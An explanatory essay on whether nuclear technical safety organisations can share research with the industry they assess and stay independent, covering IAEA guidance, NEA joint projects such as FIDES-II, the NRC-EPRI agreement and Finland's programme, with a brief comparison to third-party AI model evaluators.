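# Can technical safety organisations share research with the industry they assess and stay independent?

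## What is a technical safety organisation, and what does its independence consist of?

A technical safety organisation is a body of scientists and engineers that examines a dangerous technology on behalf of the authority regulating it. The idea comes from nuclear power, where the usual name is technical support organisation, or TSO. Its staff check the safety analyses for reactors, run experiments and computer models, help draft regulations and advise in emergencies. Much of what they need, from operating records to test facilities, belongs to the industry whose plants they check, and the two sides often do research together. Whether a TSO can do that and still reach its own view of a plant's safety is an old question in nuclear regulation. Artificial intelligence now raises a similar question, because the outside organisations that test AI models depend on the developers for access.

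### Licensee, regulator and TSO

Nuclear oversight involves three parties. The licensee is the firm that holds, or is applying for, permission to run a facility. It has prime responsibility for safety and must produce the analysis showing that its plant is safe. The regulator is the public authority that issues regulations, grants or refuses the licence, inspects the plant and enforces the rules. The technical safety organisation (TSO) advises the regulator. In a licensing case, it reads the licensee's submission, checks the important results with its own calculations and reports its conclusions to the regulator, which then decides.

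The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental nuclear body, sets international standards for this arrangement. Its *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016) contains the general requirements. The fullest account of TSOs is the IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions*, a 2018 reference document also known as TECDOC-1835. It quotes the requirement that a regulator obtain expert advice where necessary, and the attached condition that taking advice does not relieve the regulator of its responsibilities. A TSO's review, however thorough, never makes up for a deficient analysis by the licensee.

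TECDOC-1835 defines a TSO as an organisation, or a unit within one, "designated, or otherwise recognized by a regulatory body and/or a government" to supply the regulator with expertise and services on nuclear and radiation safety. A TSO also maintains its expertise over the long term so that the regulator can draw on it. A professor whom the regulator consults once about earthquakes is an external expert but not a TSO.

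A TSO can be internal or external to the regulator. An internal TSO is a unit of the regulator, as in the United States, Canada and Japan. The regulator can call on its staff without tendering or contracts, and they already know the regulator's procedures. But an internal TSO has no competitors, so according to the IAEA document it must take special care to keep its knowledge current. An external TSO is a separate legal entity that primarily serves the regulator under a formal arrangement. Countries with external TSOs include Belgium, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Ukraine, China and South Korea. France was among them in 2018, but it has since merged its technical body with its regulator.

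External TSOs differ a good deal from one another. Some exist by statute and others by contract, and some are small specialist offices while others are large research institutes. Figures for 2015 in the same document give an idea of the range:

| TSO | Type | Funding | Budget (€ million) | Permanent staff on TSO work | Research share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, United States | Internal | Public | 90 | 205 | 55% |
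| Technical Support Branch, Canada | Internal | Public | 24 | 280 | 3–5% |
| Bel V, Belgium | External | Private | 12 | 80 | 10% |
| VTT, Finland | External | Mixed | 20 | 200 | 72% |
| GRS, Germany | External | Mixed | 60 | 350 | 54% |
| KINS, South Korea | External | Public | 88 | 530 | 15% |
| IRSN, France (before the merger) | External | Mixed | 280 | 1,624 | 41% |

"Private" money in the funding column could mean either fees that licensees must pay by law or contracts that they are free to cancel, and the table does not separate the two. That difference probably matters more for independence than whether the money is labelled private.

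*Setting up a National Technical Support Organization for Nuclear Safety and Security* (Sneve, 2024) concludes that no single organisational model works in all circumstances. It reports on a workshop in Oslo where regulators, operators, TSOs and academics from 16 countries compared their arrangements, and it uses the 2018 definition unchanged. Small countries have a particular difficulty because the few specialists available may have to serve both the regulator and the operators.

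### Independence from whom?

TECDOC-1835 gives two reasons why a TSO should be independent. It must be free to follow a scientific approach without outside influence, and it must avoid conflicts of interest. A conflict of interest is an interest or tie that could sway an assessor's judgement, whether or not it does.

Such ties most obviously come from industry. A TSO that advises both a licensee and the regulator on the same subject has, in effect, a stake in both sides of the case. The IAEA has rules for keeping the two kinds of work apart, but its general position is that the risk is high whenever a TSO supports a licensee and must be managed systematically.

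The IAEA document also calls for some independence from the regulator. A TSO should manage itself rather than be under the regulator's full control, so that it can set its own objectives, methods, training and research. An organisation that works only on the regulator's cases may miss problems that have not yet come up in a licence application. Similarly, under the IAEA's general requirements, there must be clear limits on how far a regulator controls and directs the work of a dedicated support organisation it sets up.

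This doesn't fit the internal type well. A unit inside the regulator is less likely to work for licensees, so its risk of conflict with industry is lower, but it can hardly be free of the regulator's management. For internal TSOs, the document calls only for a clear statement of which part of the organisation supplies the science and which takes the decisions. It is also written from the TSOs' point of view, and its editorial note says that the contributors, not the agency, are responsible for its views. The TSOs have an interest in the case it makes for their autonomy, though that doesn't make the case wrong.

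### Research and safety assessment

A TSO researches how things behave and assesses whether a particular facility or product is safe enough. These two kinds of work are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about sharing depends on distinguishing them.

In most power reactors, the uranium fuel sits inside thin metal tubes, called cladding, which keep radioactive material out of the cooling water. To learn how cladding fails, researchers might heat samples in steam, record the temperature at which the tubes swell and burst, and repeat the test on tubes that have spent longer in a reactor. Because the results describe a material, they are useful to every plant that uses it and every regulator that oversees such a plant. The measured bursting temperature should be the same whoever funds the test.

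Now suppose that a licensee wants to run the fuel in one reactor for longer than its licence allows. An assessor has to decide whether the experiments cover this fuel, how much margin to demand for conditions they did not cover, whether the licensee's computer model treats the worst accidents fairly, and whether the plant as operated will stay within the limits. The furnace data help with these decisions but are not enough to settle any of them. The licensee also has a direct financial interest in the outcome, whereas its interest in the bursting temperature was less direct, if it had one at all.

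In shared research, a safety body and the firms it assesses jointly provide the money, facilities, staff or data. The case for it is that the judgement can remain separate if they share only the measurement. But the separation is not complete, because assessors rely on data and computer models that come out of research, and the needs of assessment also shape the research. Sneve records a recommendation that TSOs look for research priorities among the key uncertainties affecting the results of safety assessments. A firm that helps choose the experiments can therefore affect which uncertainties shrink, without altering any results.

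### Five parts of independence

In its 2018 safety guide on the organisation, management and staffing of regulators, the IAEA accepts that a regulator cannot be absolutely independent of the rest of government, because it works within a national legal and budgetary framework. It adds that independence does not imply an adversarial relationship with licensees. The guide discusses independence under several headings, including political, legislative and financial aspects, competence and communication. For a body that gives advice rather than orders, a slightly different division is more useful: money, access to information, staff and tools, judgement, and freedom to publish. One can check each separately, and an organisation may be strong in one and weak in another.

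Financial independence depends partly on who sets the amount of funding and whether they could cut it after an unwelcome finding. The IAEA guide allows a regulator's budget to include fees for regulatory work but not to depend on fines, and it excludes the parts of government that promote nuclear technology from approving the budget. The same tests make sense for a TSO. The size of the budget also matters. TECDOC-1835 reports a common view that maintaining expertise takes as much of a TSO's effort and resources as direct support to the regulator. A budget that covers only that support will therefore reduce the TSO's expertise, and the TSO may come to rely on the industry for knowledge.

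A TSO also needs access to information, which good funding does not guarantee. Most of the evidence about a plant, such as design documents, maintenance records and fault reports, comes from the firm that runs it. Some of it is commercially secret, so a TSO needs secure procedures before it can expect to receive it. In the nuclear case, the regulator's legal authority makes access reliable, because an applicant that withholds evidence may not get its licence. A fair test of access is whether the assessor can obtain a document that the firm would rather not share.

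A safety body needs staff who can interpret the information it receives. The IAEA guide says that the independence of a regulator's decisions depends greatly on the competence of its staff, and that a regulator buying outside advice should be an "intelligent customer", able to specify the work and evaluate the result. A TSO likewise needs people who can rebuild a licensee's calculation, and the models and equipment to do it. Recruitment complicates this, because the people who know reactors best have often worked for the companies that run them. The guide advises against placing such recruits in roles that would compromise the regulator's independence or create conflicts of interest, but it does not tell regulators to refuse them. Staff, tools, data and money together make up what one can call independent assessment capacity, which is what a safety body needs to reach and defend a judgement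 without the assessed firm's consent.

A body with all that capacity can still give way under pressure, so its judgement needs a separate check. According to the IAEA guide, outside experts should be able to form and express a technical judgement on safety criteria, free from commercial, financial and other pressures. The regulator must not steer the advice either. It may decline to follow a TSO's advice after considering it, but it is responsible for the decision. Using records, an auditor can check whether the advice reached the regulator as the TSO wrote it. Guidance calls for regulators to keep records that let others trace the advice and see how differing professional views were handled, and TECDOC-1835 recommends that TSOs record disagreements among their own experts, including any failure to reach consensus.

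Freedom to publish is the part of independence with the most qualifications. TECDOC-1835 encourages TSO staff to publish, on the ground that outside scrutiny keeps research and assessments reliable and credible. But it notes that TSOs generally coordinate their public communication with the regulator, and the IAEA guide makes the release of work done for a regulator subject to the law on public access to information and to security and confidentiality needs. Few would object to a TSO removing a trade secret or the details of a plant's defences from a report. It is more useful to ask who else can delay or stop publication, and whether they can do so because they dislike the conclusion.

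### Third-party AI evaluators

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its safety claims. Most attention goes to models from frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems. Evaluators test, for example, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, how long it can work without supervision, and whether it deceives its users. Some evaluators are non-profits, such as METR in the United States, some are companies, and some are government bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The distinction between research and assessment applies to them too. Working out how to measure a model's hacking skill is research, while judging whether a particular model is safe enough to release is a safety assessment.

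The main legal difference is that a nuclear plant needs a licence to operate, whereas most AI evaluation has developed through voluntary agreements between evaluators and developers. As of October 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union requires a frontier developer to obtain a licence before it releases a model. Evaluation itself, however, is less voluntary than it was a few years ago. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must evaluate them, and the European Commission can request access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it on the Commission's behalf. This is the nearest counterpart to the link between a nuclear regulator and its TSO. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to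 use any. Where no such provisions apply, an evaluator that asks for something the developer would rather not show can usually rely only on its agreement with the developer.

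## Why do nuclear safety bodies share research with industry, and how is it arranged?

A nuclear regulator can demand a document from a licensee, but this does not help when nobody yet knows the answer to a safety question. To find out how heavily used fuel behaves in an accident, researchers have to leave it in a reactor for years, take it to a shielded laboratory, overheat it under controlled conditions and cut it open. Few organisations can do this, and hardly any safety body can do all of it alone.

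### Reasons for sharing

The facilities needed for nuclear safety research are scarce and becoming scarcer. Fuel experiments need a test reactor, built for research rather than power, and a hot laboratory, where technicians handle highly radioactive samples by remote control. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), sets up research projects that its members pay for jointly. The NEA's *Second Framework for Irradiation Experiments (FIDES‑II)*, which describes one of these projects, lists Halden in Norway, OSIRIS in France, JMTR in Japan and NRU in Canada among the test reactors that closed within a few years of each other. Attempts to rebuild lost capabilities have sometimes been extremely slow and expensive.

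The costs are large for a safety body. NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) put the Halden programme for 2009–2011 at about €43 million, shared among 18 countries, and a French fuel project called Cabri at about €74 million over 15 years. Halden's total is about €14 million a year, more than the entire 2015 budget of Bel V, the Belgian TSO.

Even a safety body with its own test reactor would need material from industry to test. Steel that has spent decades next to a reactor core, or fuel that has been through several operating cycles, comes mostly from commercial plants, and laboratories cannot make such samples to order. The NEA's *Studsvik Material Integrity Life Extension (SMILE) Project* describes a library of reactor materials, some aged for more than 40 years. Operators also hold the records of temperatures, repairs and faults that researchers need to interpret the samples.

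The remaining reason is that a TSO needs to keep its staff skilled. If it only reads other organisations' reports, it will gradually lose the ability to find the mistakes in them. In slides that the NEA (2023) published from a week of talks on joint projects, Jean-Christophe Niel, then head of the French TSO, IRSN, cited a French rule that the institute defines research programmes to maintain the skills its assessments need. On this view, a TSO that gave up research to avoid contact with industry might end up less independent. Raymond Furstenau, then director of research at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote more bluntly in his slides that "we cannot afford to go it alone".

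All of these reasons come from people who run or benefit from shared research, so they are likely to stress its advantages. The closures and budgets are still matters of fact. But the reasons don't establish how much control industry must receive in return for its money, samples and data, and the three arrangements below differ considerably on this.

### The NEA's joint projects

The oldest arrangement began in June 1958, when the NEA's predecessor organisation and a Norwegian research institute agreed to operate the Halden reactor jointly. According to the NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), Halden continued under successive three-year programmes and became the model for later projects. The first NEA project devoted entirely to safety began in 1983 and studied accidents in which a reactor loses its cooling water. By 2012 there had been more than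 30 such projects, which lasted four years on average and involved about a dozen countries each. Two former research managers, one from the NRC and one from GRS, the German TSO, prepared this history, so it is an insiders' account.

A project normally starts with an organisation that has a facility and wants help paying for it. Its government takes a proposal to an NEA committee on the safety of nuclear installations, where regulators and TSOs are prominent. If the committee supports the idea, experts comment on it, a working group reviews it and the NEA invites other countries to join. The host country typically pays half the cost and the other participants split the rest. Participants can change the programme, and in some projects they design the last one or two tests after seeing the earlier results.

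Industry did not always have a large part in these projects. In 2001 an expert group reporting to the committee listed the facilities and programmes at risk of closure, and its recommendations inspired all the projects that started after 2000. One recommendation was to promote industry's involvement in fuel experiments. Cabri and the Studsvik Cladding Integrity Project (SCIP), which tests fuel and cladding in Sweden, both followed it. According to *SCIP*, the operator Studsvik's own description of the project, 44 organisations from 15 countries take part, including fuel manufacturers, power companies, regulators and laboratories, and all pay under one agreement.

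#### What a member of FIDES-II pays and receives

FIDES-II, the current framework for testing fuel and materials in reactors, grew out of the closure of Halden. Its contract is public, which makes it possible to see who has what powers. The NEA's *Agreement on the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency Framework for Irradiation Experiments II* names 28 initial members and gives the fees for two three-year terms, the second of which ends in March 2027. The fees total €27.1 million. These are some of the members:

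| Member | Type of organisation | Fees for both terms (€ million) | Share of all fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, United States | Regulator | 3.84 | 14.2% |
| EDF, France | Power company | 2.90 | 10.7% |
| NRA, Japan | Regulator | 2.16 | 8.0% |
| CRIEPI, Japan | Industry research institute | 1.93 | 7.1% |
| GRS, Germany | TSO | 1.20 | 4.4% |
| EPRI, United States | Industry research institute | 1.15 | 4.2% |
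| Westinghouse Electric Sweden | Fuel manufacturer | 0.97 | 3.6% |
| IRSN, France (before the merger) | TSO | 0.77 | 2.8% |
| KAERI, South Korea | Public research institute | 0.07 | 0.3% |

GRS, for example, owes €600,300 for the second term and must also cover its own staff time and travel. The NEA values the work planned for that term at about €30 million, of which members' fees cover €13 million. Much of the rest presumably comes from the organisations that propose and host the experiments, since they must contribute money or services. Its fee is therefore about 2% of the value of a programme that GRS could not run itself. In return, GRS receives the results of nine sets of experiments, a seat on the governing board, the right to nominate someone to the technical advisory group and a vote on future work.

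As a bargain this is hard to beat. But GRS does not receive the results on the same terms as everyone else.

#### Who chooses the questions

Each set of experiments has a core group of members with a special interest in it, including the organisation that will run the tests. The core group writes the proposal and contributes resources. The technical advisory group reviews the proposals, and the governing board decides which to fund. Every member has one representative on the board, which tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the support of members who pay at least two-thirds of the fees.

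Power companies, reactor and fuel manufacturers and industry research institutes together pay about 34% of the fees. Because votes are weighted by money, that is just enough to block any decision of this kind if they all vote the same way, which gives industry a potential veto over the shared programme. Regulators and their TSOs could do the same, since they pay almost exactly the same share, counting the contribution that the Swiss regulator makes jointly with a research institute. Neither group could get a programme approved without the public research institutes and ministries that pay most of the rest. Voting by blocs may well be rare, because a power company and the manufacturer that sells it fuel don't always want the same thing.

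The proposals show the effect of industry's interest more clearly. One set of tests (LOC-HBu) examines what happens to fuel with high burn-up when a reactor loses its coolant. Burn-up is the amount of energy a given quantity of fuel has produced, and operators want to increase it so that they can refuel less often and use less uranium. According to the programme description, the tests support "burnup extension needs". EDF is in the core group for another set of tests, which raises the power in a fuel rod until its centre starts to melt, to measure how much margin operators really have.

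A third example, HERA, simulates a sudden surge of power. In most earlier experiments of this kind the surge lasted 5 to 30 milliseconds, whereas in a commercial reactor it would probably last 30 to 80. The older tests also used heavily corroded cladding. Shorter surges and corrosion both make fuel more likely to fail, so limits based on those tests may be stricter than modern fuel requires. HERA is meant to measure the difference. Its core group consists of the NRC, IRSN, the US Department of Energy, a Japanese research agency and Westinghouse, which provides access to the high burn-up fuel.

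A regulator has good reason to want to know where the true limit lies, but the experiment could also save operators money if it succeeds. Firms have less incentive to propose tests of whether an existing limit is too lax. A programme built from proposals by interested members could therefore contain too few such tests, even if nobody suppresses a result.

Choosing the research question limits what a project can learn, but there is evidence that it doesn't determine the answer. The NEA's *Halden Reactor Project* credits tests at Halden with improving knowledge of how fuel can break into fragments, move inside the cladding and escape when the cladding bursts. This finding is inconvenient for companies that want to keep fuel in reactors for longer, and LOC-HBu is now studying the same problem. Experiments can also reveal effects that nobody asked about. In a joint project on molten reactor cores,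 for example, researchers found that iron affected how the melt moved at the bottom of the reactor vessel.

The need to keep facilities open also affects the choice of experiments. If a project is partly meant to save a reactor, its members must find experiments that suit that reactor, even if other experiments would otherwise come first. Furstenau's slides listed the challenges of FIDES-II, which included balancing the need to maintain capability with the need to obtain test results, and the needs of existing reactors with those of advanced ones.

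#### Who runs the tests

The facility's owner, called the "operating agent", normally carries out the work. For HERA this is Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, and for the fuel-melting tests the Belgian and French research centres SCK CEN and CEA. Commercial plants also take part. One programme plans to irradiate samples of new cladding in the Temelín power station in the Czech Republic, for about 14 months in one case and 30 in another. Sometimes the regulator is the operating agent. The NRC ran 16 joint experiments on how water refloods an overheated core, and simulations of the results revealed deficiencies in analysts' computer models.

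Whoever runs a test controls the raw measurements, so customers may not know if results have been manipulated. This happened at the Halden reactor, whose operator, the Norwegian Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), investigated misconduct in work it had done for individual customers. IFE's *Report on the Halden reactor investigation* acknowledges that data or test set-ups had departed from the agreed procedures and specifications, and that those responsible had concealed this in a way that was very hard to detect. The Norwegian radiation and nuclear safety regulator, DSA, describes the misconduct as manipulating experimental results and changing set-ups without informing the customers. DSA also contacted the regulators of the countries concerned so that they could follow up the consequences.

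IFE says its investigation found no irregularities in the joint NEA project. IFE was investigating its own conduct, but a joint project may be harder to corrupt, because its members often predict a test's results beforehand and compare their models with the data afterwards, which gives them many chances to notice an altered result. The case also shows that shared research has dangers besides industry pressure. When a few reactors supply the evidence for many countries, an error at one can affect safety assessments in all of those countries, and there may be no other reactor in which to repeat the experiment.

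#### Who owns, interprets and publishes the results

The members of a core group jointly own the results of their experiments. Other members may use them only for "internal research and development purposes". Read literally, this allows a TSO to use the results to improve a computer model, but perhaps not to quote them in a safety assessment that others will read. A TSO also needs the board's written approval and a confidentiality agreement to pass results to its own regulator, unless the regulator is a member or on a list of permitted outsiders.

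Participants have much more freedom in interpreting the data. According to the NEA's history, they may interpret and use it at their own discretion, although they are encouraged to work together. The operating agent usually offers a first interpretation of what happened, and several teams then test their models against it. FIDES-II members receive the results without any guarantee of accuracy and rely on them at their own risk. These terms protect the supplier from liability, but they also mean no member has to accept another's conclusion. A regulator and a power company can therefore disagree about the margin implied by the same measurement.

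Safety bodies give up more on publication than on any other point. While results are confidential, a member must get approval from the board, or from an advisory group acting for it, before publishing them or presenting them at a conference. Confidentiality lasts until October 2031, nine years after the agreement took effect, unless the board chooses another period. After that, NEA member countries can get the results on request, which is not the same as publication. Under the more usual practice that the NEA described in 2012, reports reached all member countries within three years after a project ended.

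When the board falls back on a two-thirds vote, the companies could in principle use their 34% to delay publication as well as block an experiment. Protecting commercial secrets is a good reason for some delay, because a manufacturer that supplies new cladding will not want rivals outside the project to see how it performed. But the contract does not limit refusals to that reason. An outside scientist who suspects that a regulator has misread the data may have to wait years to check.

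In April 2026 the members met in Belgium to settle the programme for the term beginning in April 2027. The technical advisory group had ranked the proposals, and the board chose among several scenarios built from that list (NEA, 2026). The ranking means that proposals are formally assessed on technical merit before the board votes. Under the existing contract, a further extension needs written approval from every member, so any company or regulator can veto it unless the members draw up a new agreement.

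### The agreement between the NRC and EPRI

The American arrangement involves only two organisations, the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that the power industry funds. The NRC's internal TSO, the Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, studies the matters that the NRC regulates. The NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with EPRI opens by stating that the office does independent research, while EPRI works in the public interest and on behalf of the industry.

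The NRC and EPRI signed their first memorandum in 1997. Weiss reported in *NRC, EPRI Renew Co-Op Research Agreement* that they renewed it in 2016 and again in September 2021, with plant ageing among the subjects. The NRC's official list, *Memoranda of Understanding*, dates the latest renewal to 28 September 2021. The renewed memorandum was due to end on 30 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the parties have replaced it.

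The memorandum between the NRC and EPRI is non-binding and does not itself commit either side to pay the other, so each has to fund its own part of the work. Its stated aim is cooperation on topics of mutual interest, so the two choose joint topics by agreement and either can decline. This gives industry less power over the regulator's programme than FIDES-II does, because EPRI cannot outvote the NRC or stop it from studying a question alone. The NRC's research office is also large enough to do so for at least some questions.

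The collaboration can extend to jointly writing a method for assessing fire risk. In 2005 the NRC's research office and EPRI published *NUREG/CR-6850* together, each under its own report number. It explains how to estimate the probability that a fire in a nuclear plant will lead to reactor core damage. An analyst divides the plant into areas, estimates how often fires start in each, and works out which cables and equipment a fire could disable before someone puts it out. The analyst then calculates the chance that the remaining safety systems fail.

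This is closer to safety assessment than the fuel experiments are, because a fire risk method contains many judgements, such as how intensely an electrical cabinet burns or how quickly operators respond. Plants use the method to support applications to the NRC, which then reviews calculations based on a procedure that its own research office helped write. The NRC may understand those calculations better as a result, but may also find it harder to question an assumption that its own staff have already accepted.

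Industry representatives later complained that the jointly written method overstated fire risk and did not match what had happened at operating plants. The NRC and EPRI then worked together on new figures for how often fires start and how much heat equipment gives off. The complaint counts against the idea that joint authorship simply gave the industry what it wanted. It does not show that the original method was right, since companies would prefer lower estimates in any case.

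The dispute also shows that the industry can influence risk estimates through the data behind them. To estimate how often fires start, analysts need a record of past fires, and EPRI has maintained the main database of fires at American plants. The NRC can inspect plants and require them to report serious events, but minor fires also affect the statistics, and the companies know the most about those. If the industry's researchers decide which events to count and how to classify them, they can affect an estimate long before anyone writes an application. A safety body in this position needs the original event reports and staff with time to read them, as well as a table of frequencies.

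Both bodies are also paying members of the NEA's FIDES-II framework. EPRI and the French research centre CEA supply stainless steel for one set of FIDES-II experiments, which measure how stress in metal parts relaxes under irradiation. The two bodies would therefore still share research if their bilateral memorandum expired.

### Finland's national programme

Finland's Nuclear Energy Act requires nuclear licensees to pay an annual charge into the State Nuclear Waste Management Fund, which finances research on reactor safety. Under the act, the research is meant to ensure that the authorities have enough expertise available if an unforeseen safety problem arises, and its results must be suitable for publication.

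Finnish licensees have to pay the charge even if the previous year's research raised awkward questions. By contrast, an American power company that dislikes EPRI's work with the NRC can press EPRI to drop it, and a member of FIDES-II can leave with six months' notice. A similar levy is one option for funding AI evaluation.

*EU Member States' Research and Development Activities in Reactor Safety* (Simola, 2017), the main published description of how the programme works, is a few years old and covers SAFIR2018, which ran from 2015 to 2018. The government led SAFIR2018, and the fund and other nuclear organisations paid for it. The Finnish regulator, STUK, had a central role. Six reference groups, covering subjects such as severe accidents, reactor fuel, and automation and human factors, guided the projects. VTT, the state's technical research centre, coordinated the programme and was its largest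 research partner, and Lappeenranta University of Technology was important for experiments on heat and water flow.

All the Finnish organisations with a stake in nuclear safety took part, including the licensees. So although licensees cannot stop paying the compulsory charge, they still have a chance to influence the topics. Their business plans also affect the research, even without any lobbying. When the programme began, Finland expected an application to operate one new plant and another to build one, as well as the modernisation of automation systems at two existing units. Simola notes that these licensing processes influenced the research in many ways. It makes sense for a regulator to prepare for the applications it will receive, but this means that the industry's investment schedule partly determines what the country studies, and a problem unrelated to any application may have to wait.

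The successor programme, SAFER2028, continues to connect Finnish research with larger projects abroad. In 2023 VTT began a SAFER2028 study of material from the reactor vessel at Barsebäck, a closed Swedish plant. VTT shares the data with SMILE, an NEA project with a budget of about €15.5 million and participants from ten countries. SMILE's first phase was due to end in December 2025, and in 2024 its members were discussing a second phase for 2026–2030. National research of this kind lets a country with few reactors take part in work it could not finance alone.

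VTT is the hardest part of the Finnish arrangement to judge. It is a TSO that supports STUK, but it also does research and analysis for the utilities that STUK regulates. It also coordinated the SAFIR2018 programme and received a large part of the programme's work. A VTT specialist might develop a model with money from the fund, use it in a study for a power company and later be the obvious person to advise STUK on that company's application. Even a specialist acting in good faith could find it difficult to criticise a method that colleagues had sold to the applicant.

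The practical argument for letting VTT work for both STUK and the utilities is that Finland, as Sneve reported, has too few experts to maintain two complete sets. If VTT refused all work for utilities, it might lose income, contact with operating plants and some of its staff, and STUK would then receive advice from people who knew less. This is a serious argument, but it does not show that VTT's advice remains independent. Nor does the levy ensure independence, because it governs the money for the research programme and not the contracts that VTT signs with utilities. Finland has to rely on keeping the people and the cases apart within VTT, and on STUK having enough expertise of its own to notice when the advice favours the applicant.

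## What rules keep shared research apart from safety assessment?

Like Finland, some other countries let one institute serve both their regulator and their power companies. The IAEA accepts that this happens and has rules for keeping the two kinds of work apart, but the rules' authority depends on which document they appear in. Its safety requirements state what governments and regulators "shall" do, its safety guides recommend ways of doing it, and technical documents such as TECDOC-1835 only describe good practice. The most detailed rule on separation is in TECDOC-1835, so it carries the least authority.

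### Requirement 20 and its exception

Requirement 20 of the IAEA's general requirements, GSR Part 1 (Rev. 1), covers a regulator's use of outside advice. Paragraph 4.20, as quoted in the IAEA's TECDOC-1835, calls for arrangements "to ensure that there is no conflict of interest" for organisations that advise the regulator. Paragraph 4.21 allows an exception when the regulator can get the advice it needs only from an organisation whose interests may conflict with its own. The regulator must then monitor the process and carefully check the advice for conflicts of interest. Without this exception, paragraph 4.20 might rule out VTT and many other institutes that work with industry.

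The exception depends on the word "only", which, read literally, excludes an adviser who is merely cheaper or more convenient. In practice, though, the regulator is likely to decide whether anyone else is available, and one that never looks abroad will usually conclude that its national institute is the only choice. These paragraphs also give no method for checking advice for a conflict of interest. A regulator could ask a second expert to repeat the most important calculation, or look at whether the adviser settled every doubtful assumption in the applicant's favour, but either check requires staff who understand the calculation.

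A footnote to the requirement concerns organisations that advise a licensee "on the same subject". A TSO that tests new cladding for a manufacturer and then reviews an application to use it is working on the same subject, while one that calibrates a plant's radiation meters and reviews its fuel probably is not. Internal TSOs sometimes provide minor services to licensees, such as measuring radiation doses, calibrating instruments or running quality tests. Even for these services, the IAEA document calls for the same precautions as for an external TSO.

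The IAEA's *Use of External Experts by the Regulatory Body* (GSG-4, 2013) was the guide to putting this requirement into practice. It covered how a regulator should decide whether it needs outside advice, find a suitable provider and arrange a contract. The draft's approach to conflicts of interest was controversial. In comments that the IAEA (2011) collected from member countries, the United Kingdom called the draft "unnecessarily prescriptive" and wanted regulators to identify and manage potential conflicts instead of looking for providers that had none.

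Britain's own arrangements help explain its position. In 2015 one of its TSOs was the Regulatory Support Directorate of Amec Foster Wheeler, a commercial engineering company that also had customers in the nuclear industry. A rule against all conflicts would have excluded most such firms, along with their expertise. The weakness of the British approach is that "managing" a conflict is vague unless someone states what has to be separate.

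Another comment on the draft was that a contract should not tie a regulator to a provider after the provider's competent people have left. The IAEA accepted this comment and expanded the guide's treatment of competence. This matters for shared research because a regulator that hires an institute relies on a handful of people there, and their ties to industry may differ from the institute's.

The IAEA's *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (2018) has replaced GSG-4, so the same guide now covers outside experts and a regulator's own staff.

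### The four-part rule

TECDOC-1835 approaches the problem from the TSO's side. A TSO that provides similar services to the regulator and to licensees needs a policy of functional separation, which means keeping those who work for or with a firm apart from those who assess it. It must also tell the regulator in advance about its work for licensees. The two kinds of work should then involve:

1. different analyses;
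2. different people;
3. different equipment;
4. different tools, software and methods.

The rule on analyses is the strictest. A TSO that is helping the regulator review a new facility must not take any part in the applicant's side of the licensing process. This applies to the whole organisation, so one department could not write a chapter of the application for another to review.

The rule on people follows the principle that nobody should review their own work. The document's example is a case that is easy to overlook. An expert who has done an analysis for the regulator should not later do the confirmatory analysis for the licensee, even with different tools. That expert would have a reason to defend the earlier answer, regardless of who was paying.

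European TSOs have a similar rule. Their network, ETSON (2013), states in its guide to safety assessment that assessors should not have participated in the work they assess. ETSON also states that a TSO should refuse work that is likely to lead it to assess itself, and should be able to avoid or suspend an assessment that comes under commercial or financial pressure. The power to suspend is useful because some conflicts appear only after a review has begun, for instance when an applicant offers the TSO a large contract.

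The rules on equipment and tools are weaker. A safety assessment often relies on a computer code, a program that calculates how fuel, water and steam behave in an accident. If the licensee and the TSO use the same code, a fault in it can give both the same wrong answer. TECDOC-1835 therefore recommends that they use different tools, but only if the alternatives are equally reliable and the staff have enough experience with them. It acknowledges that in many areas the regulator and industry use the same analytical tools and experimental methods. In those areas, it recommends that, at a minimum, different people or teams use the tools independently.

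There is a good argument for this concession. A code for reactor accidents may take decades to develop and test against experiments. A second code that few people have used could contain more faults than the first, and nobody would learn much from a disagreement between the two. Independent use of a good code is also a real check, because each team has to make its own choices about how to represent the plant. Comparing their results can reveal typing errors, missing components and assumptions that affect the answer more than anyone realised.

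But two teams can't reveal an error they both inherit from the code by using it independently. The same is true of a laboratory method that always gives slightly high readings. The four-part rule therefore separates people much more firmly than their evidence, and sharing research makes the evidence even less separate.

### Six conditions for sharing research

The four-part rule covers services that a TSO provides to licensees, but does not mention research that the two fund jointly. Elsewhere in the same document, the IAEA describes participation in international collaborative research as essential for TSOs. It does not connect this with the rule on separation, but one can gather six relevant conditions from different parts of the document.

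| Condition | What it requires | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | The TSO takes no part in preparing an application that it will review | A TSO department writes the applicant's accident analysis |
| Separate people | Nobody reviews their own work | The scientist who did a study for the applicant decides whether it is adequate |
| Separate or independently used tools | The TSO uses different tools if equally reliable ones exist, and otherwise a different team uses the same tools independently | The reviewer reruns the applicant's computer file without rebuilding the model |
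| Stable and sufficient money and staff | The TSO can support the regulator and also maintain its expertise over the long term | The TSO needs the applicant's next contract to keep its fuel specialists |
| Advance disclosure | The TSO tells the regulator about work for licensees beforehand | The regulator learns of a contract while reading the finished advice |
| Regulator's sole decision | The regulator alone decides the case | The regulator treats a joint research report as its ruling |

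The condition on money and staff matters as much as the separation rules. TECDOC-1835 says that a TSO's budget must be stable and sufficient, should identify the money for research and training, and needs periodic review. Separation also costs money, because a TSO that has to assign different people to research and review needs more specialists than one that lets the same person do both. If a government requires separation but funds only one team, a breach is almost inevitable.

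Disclosure has to come in advance because the regulator has fewer options later. If the regulator knows that a TSO is about to start work for a future applicant, it can ask the TSO to decline the work or keep some staff off it, or it can arrange for another adviser. A year later, it may have to choose between advice from people with a conflict of interest and no advice.

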